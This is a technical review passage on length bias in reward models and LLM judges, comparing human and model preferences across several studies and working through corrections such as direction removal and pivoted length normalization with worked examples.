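In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments of rewritten answers with those of models. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had a language model lengthen an answer to each. The model then shortened the result, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers did the same for four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

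People didn't generally favor the features when they were isolated in this way. Across the five features, the correlation with human choices averaged −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36. LLM judges also departed from the human majority, most of all on length and vagueness. This is evidence that people don't strongly prefer such features in themselves, and it suggests that human labels are safer than LLM labels for setting a target.

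It is weaker evidence about length alone. The −0.12 is an average over five features, and with 100 pairs, any preference rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The longer answers also added some content. In the paper's own example, a sentence saying that exercise improves heart health, builds muscle and reduces stress becomes one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. People may have chosen the long version for its detail or the short one because they disliked the jargon.

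*AudioJudge* (2025) had models that can judge audio compare spoken chatbot responses, and examined pairs that people had rated as ties but in which one response was at least five tokens longer. Every model favored the longer response, and the effect was statistically significant. A human tie can hide a slight preference, so the models may sometimes have responded to a real difference in content. But if they were only making random errors, they would have picked the shorter response just as often.

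Even so, one of these models, GPT-4o-Audio, ranked whole systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias didn't favor particular systems. Labels good enough to rank chatbots can therefore still be wrong about length, so agreement on rankings isn't a reason to trust them for a target curve.

*AudioJudge* also cites Saito and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people, too, prefer longer responses when the content is otherwise equal. That conflicts with the rewriting experiment, or at least limits how far it generalizes. People can recognize padding when asked about it, as Ghafari and colleagues' raters did when they judged which answers were concise, but they may or may not penalize it when asked which answer is better.

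For LLM labels, the evidence is more consistent. Three of five judges favored Soumik's expanded answers, and Borisov and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. They also cite a finding that verbose answers are often less accurate than concise ones. On tasks where that holds, a correct target curve would fall with length.

Length-matched pairs are useful for comparing models, but they can't supply a target curve. AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues describe, matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer being tested. This keeps length from deciding the result, but pairs of equal length can't show how much extra length is worth.

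Hiring experts would help mainly where annotators can't tell whether added detail is correct. To find out whether experts are also less biased toward long answers, researchers would have to give experts and crowd workers the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair a padded version of the other. With ordinary pairs, any difference between the groups could also come from the experts' better knowledge of the subject.

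### Which labels could set a target curve

Existing preference labels add no cost, but they combine all three explanations, so they shouldn't set the target on their own. LLM labels are cheap to produce in bulk. *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) argues that they are consistent and typically better than ordinary crowd workers' labels, but may be biased. If they consistently favor length, the target would contain the bias it is supposed to remove.

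A padded copy of an answer shouldn't beat the original, so the correct judgment is known in advance. An LLM can write the copies, and people need to check only a sample for new facts or errors. These pairs establish how a correction should treat padding, but they give no information about longer answers that cover more.

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can sample many responses to the same problem and plot the share that is correct at each length. A program checks the answers, so the results don't depend on human judgment. The responses should come from the model whose answers the reward model will score, because length and accuracy may be related differently in another model's responses. The curve covers only correctness, so it can't show whether a longer explanation helps a student.

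For open-ended questions, the best candidate is a new set of human labels on pairs of answers from the same model, with a separate rating for length. The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, include a rating from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to the request in the prompt. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. With this rating, developers can see whether annotators prefer answers they consider long for the question. But a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is brief, so the scale doesn't separate padding from coverage. Developers would still need padded copies of answers to measure how much annotators like length in itself.

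The cost is manageable. Participants in *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of preferences between image descriptions, earned $14 an hour. Reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes at 240 words per minute. Measuring a preference rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 pairs. With three votes per pair, that is 125 hours of work, or $1,750 at the same wage. A curve with five length groups would cost about $8,750, before platform fees and checks, and more if the answers are longer or the annotators are experts.

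Search researchers can't get an unbiased curve so easily, because relevant documents are rare. In the 1996 data, judges had marked only about one in 3,800 combinations of query and document as relevant, so someone who judged random documents from every length group would have to read about 3,800 to find a relevant one. Buckley and colleagues examined move-to-front pooling, which gives priority to systems that have just supplied a relevant document. With this method, judges found 79% of the relevant documents in a pool while reading only 48% of the irrelevant ones. TREC could then look about twice as far down each ranking for the same money, but Buckley and colleagues still consider that too shallow for very large collections.

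## How strongly do current reward models and LLM judges favor long answers?

In one 2023 study, a reward based only on length worked almost as well as a trained reward model. Singhal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go*, ran reinforcement learning on three datasets, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Automated judges then compared each trained model with its starting point. The models trained on length won 56%, 59% and 64% of these comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for the models trained with a reward model. On one dataset, WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length. The judges may have favored length too, but that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the length-only model did nearly as well with responses about half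 as long as the other model's (118 tokens against 230).

### Correct answers, short and long

Several newer reward models are biased toward short answers instead. In March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models for *One Bias After Another*. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the better response. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

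The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution and one wrong one, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, at 477 words on average. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

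| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

A correct solution is still correct when it is long, so an unbiased reward model should do equally well in both columns. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, and its 84% in the other column came from favoring the longer one. Testing it only on problems with longer correct solutions would make it look good at math. The AllenAI model could usually identify the correct solution, but it lost most of that ability when the correct solution was longer.

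The researchers suggest that the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose responses. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model with and without the curation. The result resembles the 1996 finding that cosine normalization, an existing length correction, put long documents at a disadvantage.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

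*One Bias After Another* also presents a length correction that works inside the reward model. It changes the vector, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes the score, by removing the part associated with verbosity:

1. Run verbose and concise correct solutions through the reward model, and average the vectors of each group.
2. Subtract the concise average from the verbose one and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $p$.
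3. For a new response with vector $h$, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

4. Let the last layer score $h'$ instead of $h$.

If the last layer computes a weighted sum $w^\top h$, as it does in many reward models, the correction changes the score by

$$-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

Here $p^\top h$ is how verbose the response is according to the model's representation, and $w^\top p$ is how much the model rewards verbosity. Suppose $w^\top p$ is −0.5, so the model penalizes verbosity. The correction then adds 1.5 points to a verbose response with $p^\top h=3$ and 0.5 to a concise one with $p^\top h=1$, so the verbose response gains 1 point relative to the concise one. If the model rewards verbosity, $w^\top p$ is positive and the verbose response's score falls relative to the concise one's. The same procedure therefore corrects both kinds of error, whereas a developer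 who subtracts a length penalty must already know which way the model errs.

After the correction, the results were as follows. The last two columns give accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers many tasks besides math:

| Reward model | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
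| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | 79.8% | 77.9% |

With the length correction, the AllenAI model recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost on verbose solutions, without losing accuracy on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model is now equally accurate at both lengths, but only because it performs at chance on both, since removing a misleading length signal doesn't make a model able to recognize correct answers.

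Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss because it is within 5 points. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard span only about 5 points, and the AllenAI model's loss of 1.9 points could change its rank.

The benefit was also small in best-of-n selection, where each reward model picked one of 64 solutions to a math problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

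For open-ended prompts, the researchers computed a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of prompts. An automated judge, adjusted for length, then compared the responses picked with and without the correction. It preferred the corrected picks for four of the reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the AllenAI model, which had gained the most among the newer models on verbose math solutions, the corrected picks had a win rate of only 46.2%.

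### Three measures that disagree about the same models

Many studies measure length bias as a correlation between length and reward. There are two common versions. A pooled correlation puts responses to all prompts together. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. *One Bias After Another* reports both, so they can be set beside the test with correct and wrong solutions:

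| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, open-ended | Within-prompt, math | Verbose minus concise accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −25.0 |

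Four of the five models penalize length, according to the last column, even though the pooled correlation suggests that all five favor long responses. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would add a length penalty to the AllenAI model and make its main error worse. The pooled correlation is also misleading about the effect of the correction. It rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model, although the model had become much better at recognizing verbose correct solutions.

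A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Peru | 10 | 2 |
| Capital of Peru | 20 | 1 |
| Weekly meal plan | 300 | 6 |
| Weekly meal plan | 400 | 5 |

The shorter response scores higher for both prompts, but the pooled correlation is 0.91 because the prompt that needs longer responses also has higher scores. Subtracting 4 from both meal-plan scores would change the pooled correlation to −0.16. It wouldn't change the model's predicted preferences, which depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The pooled correlation therefore depends partly on the offset between different prompts' scores, which the training data doesn't determine.

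The within-prompt correlation avoids this problem, and it matches what happens in best-of-n selection. On this measure, length matters much less than it did in 2023. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 for standard reward models on their three datasets. For the five models here, the average size of the correlation is 0.10 on open-ended prompts and 0.08 on math. The two studies used different prompts and different language models to write the responses, but the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

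A model can favor length even if its within-prompt correlation is near zero, because the responses differ in quality as well as length. If the longer solutions to a problem are wrong more often, an accurate reward model should show a negative correlation, and a correlation of zero would mean that the model favors length. The measure also covers only the lengths of the sampled responses. The AllenAI model has a correlation of 0.03 on math, but it lost 25 points when the correct solution became 2.8 times as long. Ordinary samples probably seldom differ that much in length, which would also explain why the correction did so little for best-of-n selection.

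### Changing the length and keeping the content

The most direct test is to change only an answer's length and measure how the score changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared this test with the simpler method of subtracting the average reward of short responses from that of long ones. Across the reward models they tested, the simpler method gave much larger estimates of length's effect. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly a product of the simpler method. One of the reward models had been trained to remove several biases, including length bias, and it improved less on length than the simpler method implied.

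A language model asked to change one thing in a text usually changes other things too. In one test, GPT-4o had to rewrite a film review so that it no longer started with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect.

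For length, this means lengthening a short answer, shortening the result and comparing the two rewritten versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues prepared their pairs for human annotators in the same way. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions. This assumption is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length, because a language model often adds facts when asked to lengthen an answer and may remove facts when asked to shorten it.

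In the math test in *One Bias After Another*, a model rewrote the correct solutions once to make them verbose but did not rewrite the wrong ones. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from clumsy wording or new mistakes in the rewritten steps. Shortening the verbose solutions again and scoring the results would show how much. If the reward models did as well on these as on the original concise solutions, length would be the likely cause of the drop.

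Tests for length preference also need to keep formatting fixed. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the five judges favored the formatted version, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 is a preference in every pair. Two people who read 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If a padded answer also gains bullet points, a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length.

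### Why two studies of judges seem to conflict

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether LLM judges still favor long answers.

In April, Soumik reported that three of five judges favored padded answers. In June, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reported almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was at most 0.0103, and it was below 0.005 for 17 judges. They conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to emphasize verbosity bias, at least with standard prompts for comparing two answers.

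All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs | Correlation of length and verdict in ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The columns measure different things. Neither answer in a padded pair is supposed to be better, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. Ordinary pairs often contain a clearly better answer, and a judge that identifies it will choose it regardless of length. The second column also combines the judge's preference for length with any difference in quality between longer and shorter answers. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are slightly worse on average, a judge that favors length could still show a correlation of zero.

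The difference between close and clear cases probably can't explain the whole gap. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, humans labeled 24% as ties. If Llama favored the longer answer by 0.44 in those pairs and length had no effect in the rest, its overall lead for longer answers would be about 0.11, and the correlation would be roughly the same size. That is many times larger than the 0.0011 that Norman and colleagues report. Ordinary ties may differ less in length than padded pairs do, which would lower the expected figure.

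The correlations are also surprisingly small for a sample of this size. If the true correlation were zero, chance would typically move the measured value by about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs, yet all 21 values are below 0.011. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so this is less unlikely than it would be for 21 separate samples. The audit also showed each pair in both orders, so if the analysis did not swap the lengths along with the answers, the two halves would cancel out and every judge would appear unbiased. A useful check would be to compute the same correlation for the human verdicts, which would show how strongly length and preference are linked in these pairs.

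Prompts matter as well. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, and they warn against treating the bias as solved in general. Soumik tried several prompts on the padded pairs, with these results:

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis with scoring criteria, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
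| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The judges leaned in different directions under the minimal prompt, but all five leaned toward the longer answer with the most elaborate prompt. The direction therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, and a developer can't assume that a judge from one family will always prefer short answers.

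The padded pairs also have weaknesses. With so few pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.28. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the language model that was supposed to expand an answer made it shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a preference for whichever answer was longer, so about a third of the data doesn't test padding as intended. The experiments date from April to June 2025, before many of the judges in the later audit existed.

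Running all 21 judges on more checked padded pairs, with more than one prompt, would show whether newer judges really ignore length. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would fall to about 0.06. The test would cost about $15 per judge at the $0.015 per comparison that Soumik gives for Claude Sonnet 4 with the most elaborate prompt.

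## How would pivoted normalization be fitted to a reward model?

Reward models can overrate or underrate long responses, so a developer has to measure each model's error before correcting it, as the Cornell group did for search using two curves. Nobody appears to have published the full equivalent for reward models, so the procedure described here is adapted from the 1996 method and still needs testing.

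Parts of it have precedents. The closest is *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), which subtracts from each reward an amount proportional to how far the response's length is from the average for its prompt.

### Why dividing by length fails

The search formula divides by a length factor, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists dividing the reward by the response length as a correction for length bias. The same guide notes that raw rewards have an arbitrary offset and advises subtracting the average reward for the prompt.

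Following both pieces of advice rewards padding in worse-than-average responses, because subtracting the average makes their rewards negative. Suppose one of these responses scores −1, and a padded copy twice as long also scores −1. Dividing by relative length gives −1 and −0.5, so the padded copy now ranks higher. Among better-than-average responses, the same division favors the shorter one.

A different zero point doesn't solve the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

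Division becomes possible if the developer first fixes a zero point by some other means. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes the unknown constant. They then apply the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference into a number $R$ between 0 and 1, and divide by a length factor:

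$$R'=\frac{R}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

Here $L$ is the response's length and $\bar L$ is the average length of the responses sampled for that prompt. The denominator has the same form as $1+cN$, to which the Cornell group reduced pivoted normalization, so this is effectively the same method under another name. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.25 with $\bar L$ as the pivot. They chose $\alpha$ to keep training from discouraging a top-scoring response of average length, so the value isn't an estimate of length bias.

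Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that this method pushes length in the intended direction only if rewards are non-negative. Even then, the choice of reference response can change which response wins. Suppose two responses have raw rewards of 2 and 3, and the second is twice as long. If the reference response has a reward of 0, the short response wins with an adjusted score of 0.72 to 0.66. If the reference has a reward of 2, the long response wins by 0.51 to 0.41.

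That may be useful in training, because length counts for more when the responses are already good. But it is a drawback for removing length bias, because how much the reward model favors length does not depend on the reference response.

### The additive form

The winner after correction stays the same wherever the reward scale's zero point is set only if the correction uses the difference between the two rewards. The correction therefore has to subtract from each reward an amount that depends on length and not on the reward.

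The search formula leads to a correction of this kind if it is applied to the right quantity. Another way to write the Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses. The quantity $e^r$ is always positive. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies both values of $e^r$ by the same number, which cancels. So it is safe to divide $e^r$ by the pivoted factor, $(1-\text{slope})+\text{slope}\times L/\text{pivot}$. Taking logarithms gives

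$$r'=r-\ln\left(1+\text{slope}\times\frac{L-\text{pivot}}{\text{pivot}}\right)$$

For lengths near the pivot, $\ln(1+z)$ is approximately $z$, so

$$r'=r-s\times(L-\text{pivot}),\qquad s=\frac{\text{slope}}{\text{pivot}}$$

The new slope, $s$, is the number of reward points a response loses for each extra unit of length. At $s=0$ there is no correction. If the reward model penalizes long responses too much, a negative $s$ corrects this by raising their scores.

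The straight line penalizes very long responses more than the logarithm does. With a search slope of 0.25, a response ten times as long as the pivot loses 2.25 points under the straight line and 1.2 under the logarithm.

Now compare two responses to the same prompt:

$$r_1'-r_2'=(r_1-r_2)-s\times(L_1-L_2)$$

The pivot adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the choice between responses. In search, it did affect the ranking, but only in combination with the slope. Here, a developer can set the pivot to any convenient value and concentrate on the slope and the target curve.

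A medical benchmark already uses this additive form. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts scores on HealthBench, which grades answers against a list of criteria, by subtracting

$$c\times(\text{length}-2000)$$

from each answer's score, with length in characters. On HealthBench Hard, with $c=7.84\times10^{-5}$, the adjusted scores are 25.3 out of 100 for the KMed-31B model and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters. Working backwards from these figures, KMed-31B was about 3 points ahead before the correction. A pivot of 1,000 or 5,000 characters would change both adjusted scores by the same amount and leave the 16-point gap as it is. The reversal comes entirely from the slope.

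### When the pivot matters

The pivot matters if the correction treats lengths above and below it differently. Suppose a 400-word response has a reward of 2.0, an 800-word response has a reward of 2.4, and the penalty is 0.002 points for each word above the pivot, with no bonus below it. A pivot of 500 lowers the long response's reward to 1.8, below the short one's, while a pivot of 700 lowers it only to 2.2, which is still higher.

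Several training methods work like this. DAPO, one of the methods Li and colleagues compare, applies no penalty up to a certain length, then a penalty that rises linearly to a maximum. Weng and colleagues instead give a bonus for brevity, but only to responses that have above-average quality scores and are shorter than the average for that group. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusts for how far a response's length is from the average for its prompt, up to a limit. Two responses beyond the limit get the same adjustment even if one is much longer, so moving the average changes which pairs the adjustment affects.

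Developers also need a meaningful pivot if they compare a reward with a fixed threshold, for example by keeping only responses that score above 3 as training data. Raising the pivot would put more responses above the threshold.

Some methods set the pivot separately for each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) samples 16 responses to a prompt and makes their length adjustments add up to zero, so the average reward for the prompt stays the same. Making the adjustments add up to zero doesn't change which response scores highest, but it prevents a prompt that needs long answers from receiving lower rewards overall.

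### Two curves for a reward model

For a reward model, the lengths of the responses it selects correspond to the retrieval curve, and the lengths of the responses selected using trusted labels correspond to the relevance curve. These labels might come from people who judged length separately, or from a program that checks the answers.

1. Collect a set of prompts and sample five responses to each from the language model whose answers the reward model will score.
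2. Sort the five responses to each prompt by length. The shortest goes in bin 1 and the longest in bin 5.
3. Measure each response's length relative to the middle response for its prompt, on a scale where each doubling counts as 1. A response half as long as the middle one gets −1, and one twice as long gets +1.
4. Let the reward model pick its highest-scoring response to each prompt. The share of picks in each bin is the selection curve.
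5. Let the trusted labels pick the best response to each prompt. The share in each bin is the target curve.
6. For every bin, divide the selection share by the target share and take the natural logarithm. Fit a straight line to these values against the average relative length in each bin. Its gradient is a first estimate of $s$.
7. Apply the correction to prompts that played no part in the fit, and draw both curves again.

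Sorting responses within each prompt puts one response to every prompt in every bin. The bins are therefore the same size, as in 1996, and also contain the same mix of prompts. Prompts that need long answers can't make length look valuable in general, as they did in the pooled correlations.

Length is better measured in doublings than in words, because 100 extra words change a 50-word answer much more than a 1,000-word one. *NoeVera* (2026) similarly adjusts graded answers by fitting score against the logarithm of length, with a separate starting level for each task.

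Matrenok and colleagues use a different scale, expressing each response's length and reward in standard deviations from the average for its prompt. They estimate these averages and standard deviations by sampling responses to each prompt from a reference model. They then fit one straight line over all prompts and subtract the part of the reward that length predicts. This makes the correction per token steeper for prompts whose responses are similar in length. If rewards vary equally, a prompt whose lengths have a standard deviation of 20 tokens gets a slope five times as steep as one with a standard deviation of 100. This is sensible if lengths are similar because the prompt leaves little room for long answers, but the reason could also be that the reference model's answers are all alike.

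The logarithm in step 6 also comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose both sets of picks were random, with each response's chance of selection proportional to $e^r$. A length bias of $b$ points would then multiply a response's chance by $e^b$, before the chances are rescaled to add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore $b$ plus a constant, which is about the same for every bin and so doesn't affect the gradient.

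### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Bin | Length relative to the middle response | Trusted choices | Reward model's choices | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% | 6% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 18% | 12% | −0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 24% | 20% | −0.18 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 24% | 28% | +0.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 22% | 34% | +0.44 |

The log ratio in bin 1 is $\ln(6/12)$, or −0.69, because the reward model picks the shortest response half as often as it should. In bin 5 it is $\ln(34/22)$, or 0.44.

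The pivot is the length at which the curves cross. The reward model's share is 4 points too low in bin 3 and 4 points too high in bin 4, so the curves cross about halfway between those bins, at 1.2 times the length of the middle response.

Each bin is half a doubling from the next, so the relative lengths on the scale in step 3 are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best straight line through the five log ratios is

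$$-0.14+0.56\times\text{relative length}$$

The slope is therefore 0.56 reward points per doubling of length. Suppose a 400-word response has a reward of 2.0 and an 800-word response has a reward of 2.4. The longer response is ahead by 0.4 points, but because it is twice as long, the correction lowers its reward by 0.56 points relative to the shorter one. After the correction, the shorter response is ahead by 0.16 points.

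Multiplying each of the reward model's shares by $e^{-0.56\times\text{relative length}}$ and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives a predicted new selection curve of 12%, 18%, 23%, 24% and 22%. Each share is within about 1 point of the share for the trusted choices in the same bin.

This prediction is optimistic because using the logarithm assumes that the reward model picks a response at random, when it always picks the one with the highest score. If a developer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the model would still pick the same responses, so both curves and the estimate of 0.56 would stay the same. But every gap between rewards would be ten times as large, so the correction would have to be ten times as strong to change the same picks. The top picks therefore show the direction of the model's error at each length, but not its size in reward points.

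A length correction can fail if it ignores the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues subtracted the same 0.001 points per character from the rewards of eight models, and the penalty had no effect for one of them.

The 0.56 is therefore only a starting point. A developer can try half, double and several other multiples of it on new prompts and redraw the curves each time, much as the Cornell group tried several slopes. If the trusted labels include comparisons between pairs, there is also a more direct way to find the scale. Fit

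$$P(\text{trusted label prefers }y_1)=\sigma\big(a(r_1-r_2)-b(L_1-L_2)\big)$$

to the labels, with $L$ measured in doublings, and use $s=b/a$. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes $a$ ten times smaller and $s$ ten times larger, as it should. This method needs no bins, but the two curves are still useful for seeing whether a straight line is good enough.

In the example, the relation is roughly a straight line, since the log ratio rises by between 0.22 and 0.34 from each bin to the next. It may not be straight for a real reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections for assuming a straight line, and trains a small model to learn the shape of the relation instead.

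The slope of 0.56 is also subject to chance error. Its margin of error would be about 0.2 if the example came from 500 prompts, and about 0.1 if it came from 2,000. These margins assume that the reward model's picks are independent of the picks based on the trusted labels. The two picks are often the same response, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

### Checking the fitted slope

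As in search, matching curves don't guarantee good picks, so a developer should also check how often the reward model's pick agrees with the trusted label on prompts held back from the fit. If the curves move closer together but agreement doesn't rise, the correction isn't worth using.

Developers should repeat the check for each type of task. The 1996 slope worked well across collections, but there is little reason to expect one slope to work across a reward model's tasks. The HealthBench corrections in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* use a slope 2.7 times as steep for HealthBench Hard as for HealthBench Professional, although both consist of medical questions. If the best slope is positive for conversation and negative for mathematics, a single slope fitted to both could be near zero and help with neither.

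They should also check responses from other language models. Matrenok and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had reduced its length bias on the UltraFeedback dataset. The bias remained when ArmoRM scored responses that differed from those in UltraFeedback. A slope fitted to one language model's responses may fail in the same way when a new version of that model writes differently.

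### Flat and measured targets

Huang and colleagues assume that quality doesn't vary with length on average, so their correction has a flat target, where length should make no difference to reward. The correction used by Matrenok and colleagues also has a flat target, since it removes the whole linear relation between length and reward.

In the worked example, a flat target would put 20% of the choices in every bin. Fitting the log ratios to this target gives a slope of 0.86 instead of 0.56. These are the predicted choices with each slope:

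| Bin | Trusted choices | Reward model, uncorrected | Measured target, slope 0.56 | Flat target, slope 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 12% | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 18% | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 24% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 (longest) | 22% | 34% | 22% | 17% |

The last column isn't exactly flat because a straight line can remove only the overall trend. Even so, the correction with the flat target picks the shortest response too often and the longest too rarely. The two slopes differ by 0.30 points per doubling, which is the advantage longer responses have in the trusted labels. By definition, this advantage isn't length bias, so removing it removes real quality.

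A developer with a measured target could still use Huang and colleagues' method, because it can multiply the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. In this example, a constant of 0.65 would reduce 0.86 to 0.56.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which a flat target would probably do harm. Six LLM judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, and each judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. A correction with a flat target would remove this relation.

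But the judges don't seem to have rewarded length in itself. The answers came in six sets, three from each of two language models. One model's answers were typically about 230 characters long and had an average score of 0.875. The other's were more than twice as long and averaged 0.868. The paper's explanation is that longer answers to a given question cover more of the rubric. With only two models, the second may also have written slightly worse answers and gained enough from their length to make up the difference. However, the best and worst sets both came from the model with short answers, so quality varied a good deal without any large change in length.

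A length correction can remove quality even when its slope comes from an experiment. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores, which have a maximum of 1, rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. They then used this slope to subtract the effect of length from the scores of all ten models they were testing. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 on one set of scenarios and lost second place to Kimi-K3.

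Zhao and colleagues warn that asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and they present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity test. Their caution is justified because the scores count medical points that physicians had listed in advance, so some of the 0.058 is probably a reward for correct information. Comparing each detailed answer with a padded version of the concise one would show how much comes from length alone.

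A measured target needn't be a straight line either. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system for answering medical questions, reports average HealthBench Professional scores by length for 525 answers. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The shortest answers tended to leave out points they were graded on. The benchmark's length correction gives a 1,000-character answer a bonus of 0.029, even though answers of that length scored lowest in this sample.

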